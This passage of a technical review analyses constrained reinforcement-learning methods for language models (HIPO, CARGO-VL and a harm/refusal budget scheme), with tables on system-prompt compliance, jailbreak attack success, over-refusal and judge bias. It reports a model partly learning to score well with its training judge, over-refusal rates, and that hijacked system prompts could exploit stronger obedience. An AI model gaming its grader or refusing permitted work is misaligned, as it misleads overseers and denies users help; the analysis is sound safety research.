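A limit on average harm also doesn't restrict how the harm is distributed across prompts. With two equally common prompts and a budget of 0.10, one policy might give harmful answers to each prompt 10% of the time, while another gives them 20% of the time on one prompt and never on the other. Both meet the budget, and a penalty on p is the same for both. The arcsine penalty, summed over the prompts, is 1.29 for the even policy and 0.93 for the uneven one, so it favors concentrating the harm. With groups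 of eight, the totals are 0.50 and 0.47, so this effect is much weaker. Which policy scores better overall also depends on how much reward the model would give up on each prompt.

Concentrated harm may be worse for an operator, since attackers can look for the weak topic. The problem can also arise without group normalization. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it safety compensation. They started from a language model whose average cost was already under the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average-cost constraint didn't make it safer.

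## HIPO: system-prompt compliance as the constraint

HIPO (Hierarchical Instruction Policy Optimization), a training method published in March 2026, also limits an average, but it uses GRPO and constrains disobedience instead of harm. Developers put their instructions to a chat model in a system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation and overrides conflicting requests from the user. HIPO maximizes the user's satisfaction while keeping average compliance with the system prompt above a threshold:

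maximize E[r_user] subject to E[r_sys] ≥ 0.7

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the terms used so far, the cost is 1 − r_sys and the budget is 0.3.

One system prompt in the training data tells the model to act as a sixth-grade teacher who never gives answers and always replies with a question. A student then asks for the eight parts of speech. If the model lists them, it satisfies the student but breaks the developer's rule.

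### Two queries to one judge

DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, grades each answer in two separate queries. The compliance query instructs it to identify up to three clear and important requirements in the system prompt. The compliance score starts at 1.00 and typically drops by 0.50 for a major violation and 0.10 for a minor one. The utility query instructs the model to ignore the system prompt and average four scores, for correctness, completeness, actionability and clarity. Because the two scores are separate, like the labels in Safe RLHF, the judge doesn't have to weigh compliance against helpfulness.

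On this scale, a threshold of 0.7 can still allow frequent violations. The average is 0.70 if 60% of answers contain one typical major violation and the rest are perfect (0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1.00), or if every answer contains three minor violations. The HIPO team chose 0.7 as a practically acceptable level, but unlike a limit on Girgis and colleagues' yes/no costs, it doesn't correspond to a particular violation rate.

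### The advantage and the dual update

HIPO normalizes before weighting, as Constrained GRPO does, so that differences in spread between the two scores don't distort λ. The advantage of an answer is

A = Z_user + λZ_sys

where Z_user and Z_sys are the utility and compliance scores, each normalized within a group of four. The plus sign is there because compliance is something to increase. After each policy update, the dual update sets

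λ ← max(0, λ − 0.07(r̄_sys − 0.7))

where r̄_sys is a moving average of compliance. λ starts at 2 and has a cap of 20.

Suppose the model gives four answers to the student's question, with the invented scores below.

| Answer | Utility | Compliance | Advantage at λ = 0 | At λ = 2 | At λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all eight | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.18 | −0.79 | −18.6 |
| Lists four, then asks a question | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −1.47 | −19.3 |
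| Asks a question with useful hints | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 2.25 | 24.0 |
| Declines curtly | 0.15 | 0.90 | −1.52 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

At λ = 2, training reinforces the hints and has almost no effect on the curt reply. When λ is at its cap, training strongly reinforces the curt reply too, because utility has little weight.

HIPO's advantages also grow with λ, because it gives utility a fixed weight of 1 and adds compliance with weight λ. A large λ therefore weakens the KL penalty relative to the rest of the objective. In contrast, Safe RLHF divides its update by 1 + λ, and Constrained GRPO makes its weights sum to 1.

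HIPO processes one prompt per update, and its moving average keeps 90% of its previous value. Compliance scores on conflicting test prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which could make the moving average fluctuate by nearly 0.05 even if the model stayed the same. The small step size keeps this noise from moving λ much. At a compliance of 0.56, each update adds about 0.01 to λ.

### Results on conflicting prompts

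The team used SystemCheck, with 1,800 pairs of system prompt and user message for training and 200 for testing. The user's request conflicts with the system prompt in about half of the pairs and aligns with it in the rest. The team credits the data to Mu, Lu and colleagues (*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, 2025), who collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the user messages. Those system prompts contained 5.1 testable rules on average, so a judge that considers at most three will often leave some out.

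The table gives compliance and utility on conflicting prompts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers that comply with the system prompt. Each single-objective run trains on only one of the two scores.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Compliance only | Utility only | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
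| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.38 | – | – | 0.70 / 0.72 |

When trained on a single objective, Llama-3.2-3B reached either 0.85 compliance with 0.21 utility or 0.50 compliance with 0.66 utility. HIPO reached 0.70 compliance with 0.56 utility, so it kept most of the attainable utility while bringing compliance up to the threshold. All five models started from different compliance levels and ended close to 0.7 without a weight tuned for each model, as they should if the dual update works.

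The comparison doesn't include GRPO with a constant weight on compliance, so it can't show whether adapting λ improved the trade-off or only removed the need to search for a good weight. HIPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning could also come from training on the judge's scores directly, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do.

On aligned prompts, HIPO scored 0.72 to 0.77 for compliance and 0.58 to 0.81 for utility. The untrained models scored 0.59 to 0.68 for compliance on these prompts, which means that much of their non-compliance was not caused by conflicting requests. Mu and colleagues found the same weakness in much stronger models, whose pass rates in a stress test without conflicts approached zero as the number of rules rose to 20.

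The team also examined Qwen3-1.7B's attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier text, just before it starts to answer. In the selected attention heads, the share of attention on the system prompt rose from 82.2% to 82.7%, and the share on the user's message fell from 9.9% to 9.5%. The shift is consistent across prompts but seems too small to explain much of the gain in compliance.

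### The same answers under other judges

DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied both the training signal and the main test scores, so the team had three other models grade Qwen3-1.7B's test answers with the same instructions. The scores below are compliance and utility over all 200 prompts.

| Training | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude | GPT-4o | Qwen-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.23 | 0.53 / 0.16 | 0.40 / 0.21 |
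| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Compliance only | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.22 | 0.57 / 0.04 | 0.55 / 0.13 |
| Utility only | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.65 |
| HIPO | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.44 |

HIPO beats the untrained model on both compliance and utility under every judge, so the improvement is real. Its advantage over supervised fine-tuning is less certain, because Claude rates supervised fine-tuning higher for compliance and GPT-4o rates supervised fine-tuning higher for utility.

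The compliance-only run gets the highest compliance score only under DeepSeek-V3.2, not consistently, as the HIPO paper claims. Under GPT-4o, it scores below even the utility-only run. The compliance-only model seems to have learned partly to score well with its training judge, and HIPO optimizes the same score whenever λ is above zero.

The threshold also depends on the judge. HIPO's score drops from 0.71 to 0.49 when Claude grades the same answers. Using Claude's scores in the dual update would have kept raising λ and produced a different model.

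### The multiplier during training

The HIPO paper plots λ and the moving average of compliance, but not utility. Early in training, compliance is often below 0.7 and λ rises steadily. Compliance then climbs to around 0.7 and levels off, while λ gradually falls to zero. The paper concludes that the model has learned to satisfy the constraint without a permanent penalty.

The utility-only runs give reason to doubt this. At λ = 0, HIPO's advantage depends on utility alone, and training on utility alone pushed compliance on conflicting prompts down to about 0.50. HIPO's models also scored lower on utility than the utility-only models, which suggests that the constraint was limiting utility, and it normally does so only when λ is positive. With λ at zero, further training would probably lower compliance again until the dual update raised λ. The run may have ended before compliance fell, or the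 policy may have been changing too slowly by then for the drop to be visible.

### Safety tests

After the same SystemCheck training, the team also tested Qwen3-1.7B on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. They ran each test with and without a system prompt telling the model to refuse to help with wrongdoing. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak and two HarmBench sets, and over-refusal on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. FocalLoRA fine-tunes the attention heads most sensitive to conflicts.

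| Training | WildJailbreak attacks: without → with | Over-refusal: without → with | Direct requests: without → with | Human-written jailbreaks: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% → 30.6% | 2.4% → 7.6% | 16.3% → 10.0% | 35.8% → 27.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.9% → 32.5% | 1.9% → 28.1% | 22.2% → 5.3% | 28.1% → 19.4% |
| FocalLoRA | 46.3% → 30.1% | 3.3% → 6.7% | 15.6% → 10.9% | 33.9% → 27.2% |
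| HIPO | 42.3% → 22.6% | 2.9% → 8.6% | 13.8% → 6.6% | 25.4% → 19.4% |

With the safety prompt, HIPO did best on WildJailbreak attacks. Supervised fine-tuning did slightly better on direct requests and about as well on human-written jailbreaks, but it refused 28.1% of the harmless prompts. WildJailbreak's test set has only 210 harmless prompts, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, so that rate is 59 refusals. HIPO refused 18, the untrained model 16, and FocalLoRA 14, the fewest of any method, but the differences among these three are too small to mean much.

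HIPO's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 6 percentage points lower than the untrained model's without the safety prompt and 8 points lower with it, so most of its lead doesn't come from obeying the prompt. Adding the prompt reduced the attack success rate by 20 points for HIPO, 18 for the untrained model and 24 for supervised fine-tuning.

More than a fifth of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked. The compliance threshold doesn't limit harmful answers or refusals, so a developer who wanted to limit either would have to measure it and adjust the threshold by hand. The team also warns that anyone who gains control of the system prompt could use the model's stronger obedience to make it produce harmful content.

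### What the average leaves open

HIPO's constraint applies to average compliance across all prompts, a limitation its developers acknowledge. They suggest adding safeguards during generation for highly adversarial or unfamiliar prompts.

Because the constraint averages compliance over aligned and conflicting prompts together, high compliance on aligned prompts can offset low compliance on conflicting ones. Phi-3 scored 0.68 on conflicting test prompts and 0.74 on aligned ones. Its average of 0.71 met the threshold, but it fell slightly short on the conflicting prompts, where the system prompt's priority matters most. That shortfall is within the margin of error, but the dual update doesn't correct for it because the update depends only on the average. A separate constraint on conflicting prompts would correct for it.

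HIPO's bounded scores limit the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described. A perfect answer is only 0.3 above the threshold, so it takes more than two perfect answers to offset one that scores 0. But the average would barely change if the model always broke the rules of one rarely used system prompt. Preventing that requires a stricter constraint that penalizes each violation, however good the other answers are.

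## CARGO-VL: separate limits on unsafe answers and refusals

HIPO has one constraint, so it can correct only one kind of failure. In *CARGO-VL*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set limits on two opposite failures: answering when the model should abstain, and abstaining when it should answer. They train a vision-language model that receives a question, an image and a retrieved passage. The image and passage may disagree. The model should answer if at least one of them supports the right answer, and abstain if neither does.

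An answer is "unsafe" here if the passage doesn't support it, whether or not it is harmful. An invented product launch date counts as unsafe, but a recipe for poison would count as safe if the passage contained it. The experiments therefore test whether GRPO can keep two opposing error rates within limits, and provide no direct evidence about harmful requests.

*When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) gives a reason to treat the two failures separately. When the sources conflicted, Qwen3-VL-4B abstained 31.7% of the time, while Gemma-3n-E2B made up answers 51.9% of the time. A single hallucination score would count both behaviors as the same error.

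### Four versions of one question

Catapang's benchmark, CMC-Bench, tests four evidence conditions, and Jiang and colleagues train on the same four.

| Condition | Image | Text | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Right | Right | Answer, relying on both |
| Image-correct | Right | Wrong | Answer, relying on the image |
| Text-correct | Wrong | Right | Answer, relying on the text |
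| Both-wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Abstain |

The four versions of a question form a bundle, and the model's answers to all four count as one rollout with one score. A model that always gives the same correct answer would be right on three of the four versions while ignoring the evidence. Scoring the whole bundle makes the reward depend on whether the model's behavior changes when the evidence does.

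Simple rules label the clear answers, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, labels the ambiguous ones as following the image, the text, both or neither, or as abstaining. The reward then adds up three parts:

- The average score of the four answers. On a supported version, the model earns 1 for answering, 0.8 for relying on the right source and 1 for the correct answer. On the both-wrong version, it earns 1 for abstaining.
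- Half of a transition score. This gives 0.4 for answering all three supported versions correctly, up to 0.3 for relying on the right sources, and 0.3 for answering those three versions and abstaining on the fourth.
- 0.3 times a soft minimum, a smooth stand-in for the lowest of the four scores, so that a good average can't hide a weak condition.

Under these formulas, a perfect rollout earns 3.23. One that is perfect except for answering the both-wrong version earns 2.53, and one that abstains on everything earns 0.27. So the reward discourages both failures even without a multiplier.

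### Three limits

| Multiplier | What it penalizes | Limit | Most it can rise in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_u | Answering a both-wrong version | 35% | 2.08 |
| λ_o | Abstaining on a supported version | 10% | 2.88 |
| λ_e | Missing the correct answer on a supported version | Accuracy at most 5 points below the supervised baseline | About 3 |

The first two limits rule out any policy that ignores the evidence. A model that abstained at random with probability q would need q to be at least 0.65 to meet the limit on unsafe answers and at most 0.10 to meet the limit on deferral. The third limit is needed because a wrong answer to a supported version is neither an unsafe answer nor a deferral, so a model could meet the first two limits while guessing on supported versions.

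The method averages the costs over the bundle, so an unsafe answer lowers the rollout's score by λ_u/4. After every fourth policy update, a dual update with a step size of 0.05 adjusts the multipliers and keeps them between 0 and 10. A run has 256 policy updates and 64 dual updates. Even if the model answered every both-wrong version throughout, λ_u would rise by only 64 × 0.05 × 0.65 = 2.08. The cap of 10 can therefore matter only if the multipliers start high, and the paper doesn't give their starting values.

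### A separate batch for the dual update

The dual update measures violations on a separate batch of 16 answers, which Jiang and colleagues call the risk batch and which the policy update doesn't use. Risk batches seem to make up a third of the 3,072 answers in a run (64 × 16 = 1,024), with the policy updates using the rest (256 × 8 = 2,048).

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) train ordinary classifiers on one dataset and set the multipliers on a second, independent one, much as developers choose hyperparameters on validation data. A model fits its training data, so a constraint that holds on that data is usually slightly violated on new data. A dual update based only on the training data therefore undercounts violations, and λ falls too soon. With the second dataset, their bound on the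 violations depends on that dataset's size and the number of multipliers, but not on the model's complexity. The bound relies on assumptions that a run like this one doesn't meet, but in their experiments the approach also helped in practical algorithms without guarantees.

Its benefit here depends on where the risk prompts come from. Jiang and colleagues don't reuse a risk batch for the policy update, but they don't say whether they keep its questions out of training altogether. If the questions come from the training set, the supervised stage may already have taught the model their answers, in which case the measured violation rate would be too low.

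The batch is also small. If it covers the four conditions equally, only four answers test for unsafe behavior. One unsafe answer among them lowers λ_u by 0.005, and two raise it by 0.0075. With steps this small, λ_u also responds slowly to real violations.

### Two rollouts per group

CARGO-VL weights first and normalizes afterwards, with only two rollouts per group. Let their scores after subtracting the penalties be S₁ and S₂. The mean is (S₁ + S₂)/2 and the standard deviation is |S₁ − S₂|/2. With GRPO's usual normalization, the first advantage is

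A₁ = (S₁ − S₂)/|S₁ − S₂|

which is +1 if the first rollout scores higher and −1 if it scores lower. The second advantage is the opposite, and a tie gives zero for both. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive this result for any reward, and Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, note it in their work on rewards for diversity.

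λ therefore has no effect on the size of the advantages. As in the earlier example with two answers per prompt, it matters only when it changes which rollout scores higher. With one cost, that happens when λ passes (R₁ − R₂)/(C₁ − C₂), where R and C are the rewards and costs of the two rollouts. The shared denominator that Girgis and colleagues analyzed distorts a multiplier's effect in larger groups, but here it leaves only the ranking.

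Suppose rollout 1 answers all three supported versions correctly but also answers the both-wrong version. Rollout 2 abstains on the both-wrong version, but follows the misleading text on the image-correct one. The reward formula gives them 2.533 and 2.492. With the other multipliers at zero, and leaving out the budget terms, which cancel, raising λ_u has this effect:

| λ_u | Score of rollout 1 | Score of rollout 2 | Advantage of rollout 1 | Advantage of rollout 2 |
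|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.533 | 2.492 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 2.508 | 2.492 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 2.483 | 2.492 | −1 | +1 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 2.492 | −1 | +1 |

The advantages switch sign when λ_u reaches about 0.17, and raising it further has no effect. Because a rollout has one score, its four answers share an advantage. Training therefore reinforces the unsafe answer along with the three good ones when λ_u is below this value, and discourages all four when it is above.

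If the two rollouts differ only in whether they abstain on the both-wrong version, the reward already ranks the one that abstains first, so λ_u has no effect at any value.

The dual update can still work across many bundles, because different pairs switch at different values of λ_u, and a higher λ_u reverses more of them. But its effect depends on how many pairs switch within the range that λ_u moves through. This follows from the formula, and Jiang and colleagues don't test it.

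GRPO can work well with groups of two. *It Takes Two* (Wu, 2025) reports that GRPO with two rollouts keeps 98.1% of the performance it has with sixteen, in 21% of the training time. That result concerns overall performance, not whether a changing penalty keeps its intended effect. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the penalty would again affect the size of the advantages. Rollout 1's advantage would be half the difference in scores, and would fall by 0.125 for each unit increase in λ_u.

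### Results on conflicting evidence

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 627 bundles and tested it on 283 others from CMC-Bench. They also used Modality-Bias, a set of 846 image-text conflicts that they adapted from *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025). The supervised model was the starting point for all the other trained models. Plain GRPO used only the per-answer scores, and CFPO added a bonus for responding to changes in the image. The two rows above the last each show CARGO-VL with one part removed. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

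| Model | Accuracy, image-correct | Accuracy, both-wrong | Unsupported answers | Abstentions | Modality-Bias: follows image / text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.8 | 85.0 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 3.8 / 11.6 |
| Supervised | 43.8 | 92.2 | 18.5 | 28.4 | 12.6 / 4.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 43.1 | 96.8 | 13.7 | 36.4 | 9.1 / 3.0 |
| CFPO | 43.5 | 95.1 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 11.5 / 5.7 |
| No transition score | 44.9 | 95.4 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 27.4 / 14.5 |
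| Fixed penalties | 44.9 | 94.0 | 19.6 | 28.5 | 24.0 / 10.5 |
| CARGO-VL | 48.1 | 98.2 | 7.3 | 53.2 | 29.2 / 32.4 |

The unsupported-answer and abstention rates cover the three CMC-Bench conditions in which at least one source is wrong. CARGO-VL has the fewest unsupported answers and does best when only the image is right, though it still fails on more than half of those questions.

CARGO-VL's abstention rate of 53.2% is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues treat a higher rate as better, but a perfect model would abstain on only one third of these questions, since the other two thirds have a supported answer.

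The figure also conflicts with the accuracies. CARGO-VL got 48.1% of image-correct questions right, so abstentions and unsupported answers can make up at most 51.9% of its responses there. It got every text-correct question right, so it gave neither in that condition. On both-wrong questions, the two add up to 98.2% because the benchmark counts both as correct. Averaged over the three conditions, they can make up at most 50.0% of responses, but the reported rates add up to 60.5%, and the abstention rate alone exceeds that maximum. At least one of the published figures must be wrong.

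The benchmark's accuracy on both-wrong questions doesn't measure the constraint either, because an answer that matches neither source counts as correct in the test but as unsafe in training. If the 7.3% rate of unsupported answers is right, CARGO-VL did meet its 35% limit on unsafe answers on the test questions. Even if all the unsupported answers fell on both-wrong questions, they would make up 21.9% of the answers to those questions. Answers that followed a wrong source would add 1.8%, for a total of 23.7%.

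### One set of fixed penalties

To test the adaptive multipliers, Jiang and colleagues replaced them with fixed penalties of 1.5 for an unsafe answer and 0.5 for an unnecessary abstention. Unsupported answers rose from 7.3% to 19.6%, and abstention on Modality-Bias rose from 1.1% to 42.0%. They conclude that fixed penalties made the model abstain too often.

On Modality-Bias, that depends on what the model should do. Every image in the set contradicts its text, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the ideal response is to point out the conflict instead of choosing a side. By that standard, some of the 42.0% may be good behavior. The image is also the accurate source, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered the text. The fixed-penalty model followed the false text in 10.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for CARGO-VL. CARGO-VL followed the false text slightly more often than the accurate image,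 though Jiang and colleagues count its nearly equal reliance on the two as a strength.

On CMC-Bench, the fixed penalties had the opposite effect, with abstention at 28.5% instead of 53.2%. The fixed-penalty model therefore wasn't consistently more cautious, and changing one weight might not have corrected both results.

One plausible set of fixed penalty weights did worse on most of the reported measures. Testing one set can't establish that every fixed choice would do worse, whereas Dai and colleagues tried seven weights for Safe RLHF before drawing a similar conclusion. The fixed version also dropped the penalty for lost accuracy, so the two versions differed in which errors training penalized as well as in whether the weights adapted.

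Other rows in the table make the multipliers' contribution less clear. The version without the transition score kept the adaptive multipliers but gave more unsupported answers than the fixed-penalty version. Plain GRPO, which had neither the transition score nor the multipliers, gave fewer than either version. The paper doesn't report the spread across its three runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

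With two rollouts per group, the choice between the two sets of weights matters only for pairs they rank differently. Jiang and colleagues logged the multipliers but don't report their values, so readers can't tell how many such pairs there were. A more informative test would fix all three multipliers, including the one for accuracy, at the values they reached in the adaptive run.

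## Harm and refusal budgets for a vision-language model

CARGO-VL limits unsafe answers and unnecessary abstentions, where an unsafe answer is one that the evidence doesn't support. Han sets similar opposing limits on helping with harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones, also in a vision-language model. The obvious design failed because GRPO's normalization canceled the multiplier and because the scorer's average was wrong, so the dual update targeted the wrong rate. Han calls the fix two-channel constrained GRPO.

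The policy is Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. Han trained it for 80 steps and tested it on 1,037 adversarial prompts from four benchmarks. Before training, it gave harmful answers to 17.1% of them.

### One scorer for the reward and the constraint

For each answer to a harmful prompt, a scorer estimates the probability p that the answer gives harmful help. The base reward is 1 − p, and the multiplier λ_h adds a penalty of λ_h·p, so the score is

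1 − p − λ_h·p = 1 − (1 + λ_h)p

A second multiplier, λ_r, penalizes the estimated probability of a refusal on legitimate prompts. The harm and refusal rates each have a budget of 0.10, and both multipliers follow the usual dual update, with a step size of 0.5 and a cap of 10.

On harmful prompts, the reward and the cost favor the same answers, whereas in most of the earlier systems they conflicted. The base reward already favors the least harmful answer when λ_h is zero, so raising λ_h never changes which answer in a group scores best. It changes how much harmful prompts influence training relative to legitimate prompts and the KL penalty. The model also gains no reward on harmful prompts by using up its budget.

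Han used two scorers: Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, and a frozen copy of the open model Qwen3.5-4B, used as described in *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026). The prompt for Qwen lists numbered options and ends just before the model would write a number. A program then rescales the probabilities of the possible numbers to add up to 1. This "open readout" needs no training or text generation. Neither scorer needs the image, because when the vision-language model complies, its answer usually names what the image shows. In one run without a budget, 32 of 59 harmful answers to attacks hidden in images stated the depicted activity in their first sentences.

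### How normalization cancels the multiplier

Suppose the four answers in a group have harm probabilities with mean p̄ and standard deviation σ. Their scores have a mean of 1 − (1 + λ_h)p̄ and a standard deviation of (1 + λ_h)σ. GRPO's advantage is therefore

A = −(1 + λ_h)(p − p̄) / ((1 + λ_h)σ) = −(p − p̄)/σ

The factor 1 + λ_h cancels exactly because only p varies on a harmful prompt. Weighting before normalizing therefore removes the multiplier's effect here, whereas it distorted the effect in Constrained GRPO's experiments. The table compares the resulting advantage with the unscaled advantage for four invented answers.

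| p | Score at λ_h = 0 | Score at λ_h = 4 | GRPO advantage at either value | Unscaled at λ_h = 0 | Unscaled at λ_h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −1.41 | −0.45 | −2.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −0.47 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 1.75 |

A developer watching the training logs would see λ_h rise as it should while the policy update stayed the same.

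### How a biased scorer moves the target

The dual update never uses the true harm rate g. It uses the scorer's average, which is g + b if the scorer is off by b. λ_h stops moving when that average equals the budget ε, so the true rate it steers toward is

g = ε − b

Ranking answers correctly doesn't prevent this. A scorer can put every harmful answer above every harmless one and still have the wrong average. Han's Proposition 1 uses the bias to predict which of three states the multiplier ends in:

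- **Settled.** Training can reach ε − b with some moderate λ, which then stays between zero and its cap.
- **Saturated.** ε − b is lower than any rate training can reach, so λ climbs to its cap.
- **Switched off.** The rate without a penalty is already below ε − b, so λ falls to zero.

The open readout overestimated refusals by 0.16, so with a budget of 0.10, the dual update was steering toward a true refusal rate of −0.06. Even if the model refused nothing, the estimate would be 0.16, and λ_r would rise by 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 per step. It would rise by 2.4 over 80 steps and reach its cap after about 330. The growing penalty discourages refusals that hardly occur. Since one model answers both kinds of prompts, it probably also makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

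The same scorer underestimated harm by 0.24 early in training, which put the harm target at 0.34 instead of 0.10. The readout evidently wasn't well calibrated on Han's task, although Li and Wagle had found it well calibrated on a benchmark of 231 decisions, with an average gap of about 0.06 between its probabilities and how often it was right.

A bias can also change during a run. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, analyze a yes/no judge that catches a fraction q₁ of the cases it is looking for and correctly clears a fraction q₀ of the others. Applied to harm, the measured rate is

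(q₀ + q₁ − 1)g + (1 − q₀)

A judge that catches 60% of harmful answers and clears 95% of harmless ones measures a harm rate of 0.38 when the true rate is 0.60, and about 0.08 once training has brought the true rate down to 0.05. The bias changes from −0.22 to +0.03 although the judge is the same. The measured rate also can't fall below 1 − q₀, so a judge that wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers makes any budget under 10% impossible to meet. The formula also holds for a scorer that gives probabilities if its average scores on harmful and harmless answers replace q₁ and 1 − q₀.

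### Calibrating the penalty but not the reward

To correct the average, Han had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, label a few hundred training answers, then fitted an isotonic map (a step function that never decreases) to the labels. The map converts each raw score into the share of answers with similar scores that Qwen3.8-Max labeled harmful. Where Qwen3.8-Max labeled higher-scoring answers harmful less often than lower-scoring ones, the map merges the neighboring scores into one value.

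For example, suppose six answers have raw scores of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and the third, fifth and sixth are labeled harmful. The third answer is harmful but scores lower than the fourth, which is not, so the map merges them, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The raw scores average 0.40, while the labels and the mapped scores both average 0.50. A least-squares fit always matches the average of the labels it was fitted to, and the dual update needs this average.

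On labels that Han had kept out of the fit, the map reduced both biases to about 0.01. A fixed map could still become inaccurate during training, because the changing policy becomes in effect a different model, and a judge's error rates can vary between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example in which one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.18 on one model's biology answers and 0.53 on another's. Han checked whether the map stayed accurate by labeling every training answer from one run. From step 20 on, the mapped estimates stayed within 0.03 of the labeled rates.

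In that run, the labeled harm rate over the last 20 steps was 3.2%, far below the 10% budget. The mapped estimate was therefore at most about 0.06, which would still have been lowering λ_h, so the run had not settled at its budget.

The mapped scores go into the penalty and the constraint estimate, which Han calls the control channel. The base reward keeps the raw scores:

1 − p − λ_h·m(p)

where m is the map. Because m is a step function, it can give several answers in a group the same value. If it replaced p in the base reward too, the group would lose the contrast between those answers, and a group that fell entirely on one step would have zero advantages. When Han did this with Jev as the scorer, harm was 7.0%, compared with 5.7% when only the control channel used the map. A Platt map, a smooth curve without steps, gave 8.7% and 7.6% with the open readout. Each figure comes from one seed,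 so the evidence for separating the channels is suggestive rather than strong.

### Results with the open readout

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on all 1,037 test prompts, on the 441 of them with the harmful activity written in the picture, and on HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in optimized images. HADES was not used in training or calibration. The GRPO rows are averages over three seeds, and both budgeted rows use normalize-then-weight.

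| Model | All test prompts | Activity in the picture | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.1 | – | 48.4 |
| Untrained, with a safety prompt | 5.0 | – | 12.4 |
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9 | 10.1 | 28.9 |
| Raw budgets | 7.6 | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Calibrated budgets | 4.8 | 5.1 | 12.8 |

Adding budgets with raw scores lowered harm by 1.3 percentage points, and calibrating the scores lowered it by another 2.8. Across the three seeds, the calibrated version avoided 168 harmful answers that standard GRPO gave, but gave 40 that standard GRPO avoided. It did better in every seed and on all four benchmarks.

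The large gains on image attacks are encouraging because the written request often looks harmless, such as an instruction to list the steps for the activity shown. Some of the training prompts come from one of the test benchmarks, but harm also fell from 18.1% to 10.1% on image attacks from JailbreakV, which Han didn't train on.

Han also tried fixing the open readout's problem by hand, using the unscaled advantage and one seed. Full calibration gave 7.1%, compared with 9.0% for dropping the refusal budget, 9.5% for loosening it to 0.26 to make room for the bias, and 9.7% for fixing λ_h at 2. Dropping the refusal budget also did worse over three seeds, at 9.1% compared with 6.1%. Loosening the budget makes ε − b exactly 0.10, which cancels the known refusal bias but leaves the error in the harm estimate. Calibrating only one of the two scores also gave intermediate results, 8.1% for refusal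 alone and 8.7% for harm alone.

### Four forms of the advantage

The next table compares four ways of computing the advantage, all with the open readout. The first three columns come from a single seed, and the last is an average over three seeds.

| Advantage | No budget, one seed | Raw budgets, one seed | Calibrated budgets, one seed | Calibrated budgets, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation (standard GRPO) | 8.0% | – | 10.6% | 10.2% |
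| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% | – |
| Unscaled | 13.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Normalize each objective, then weight | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

Without a budget, normalizing each objective is the same as standard GRPO, so those two rows start from the same run.

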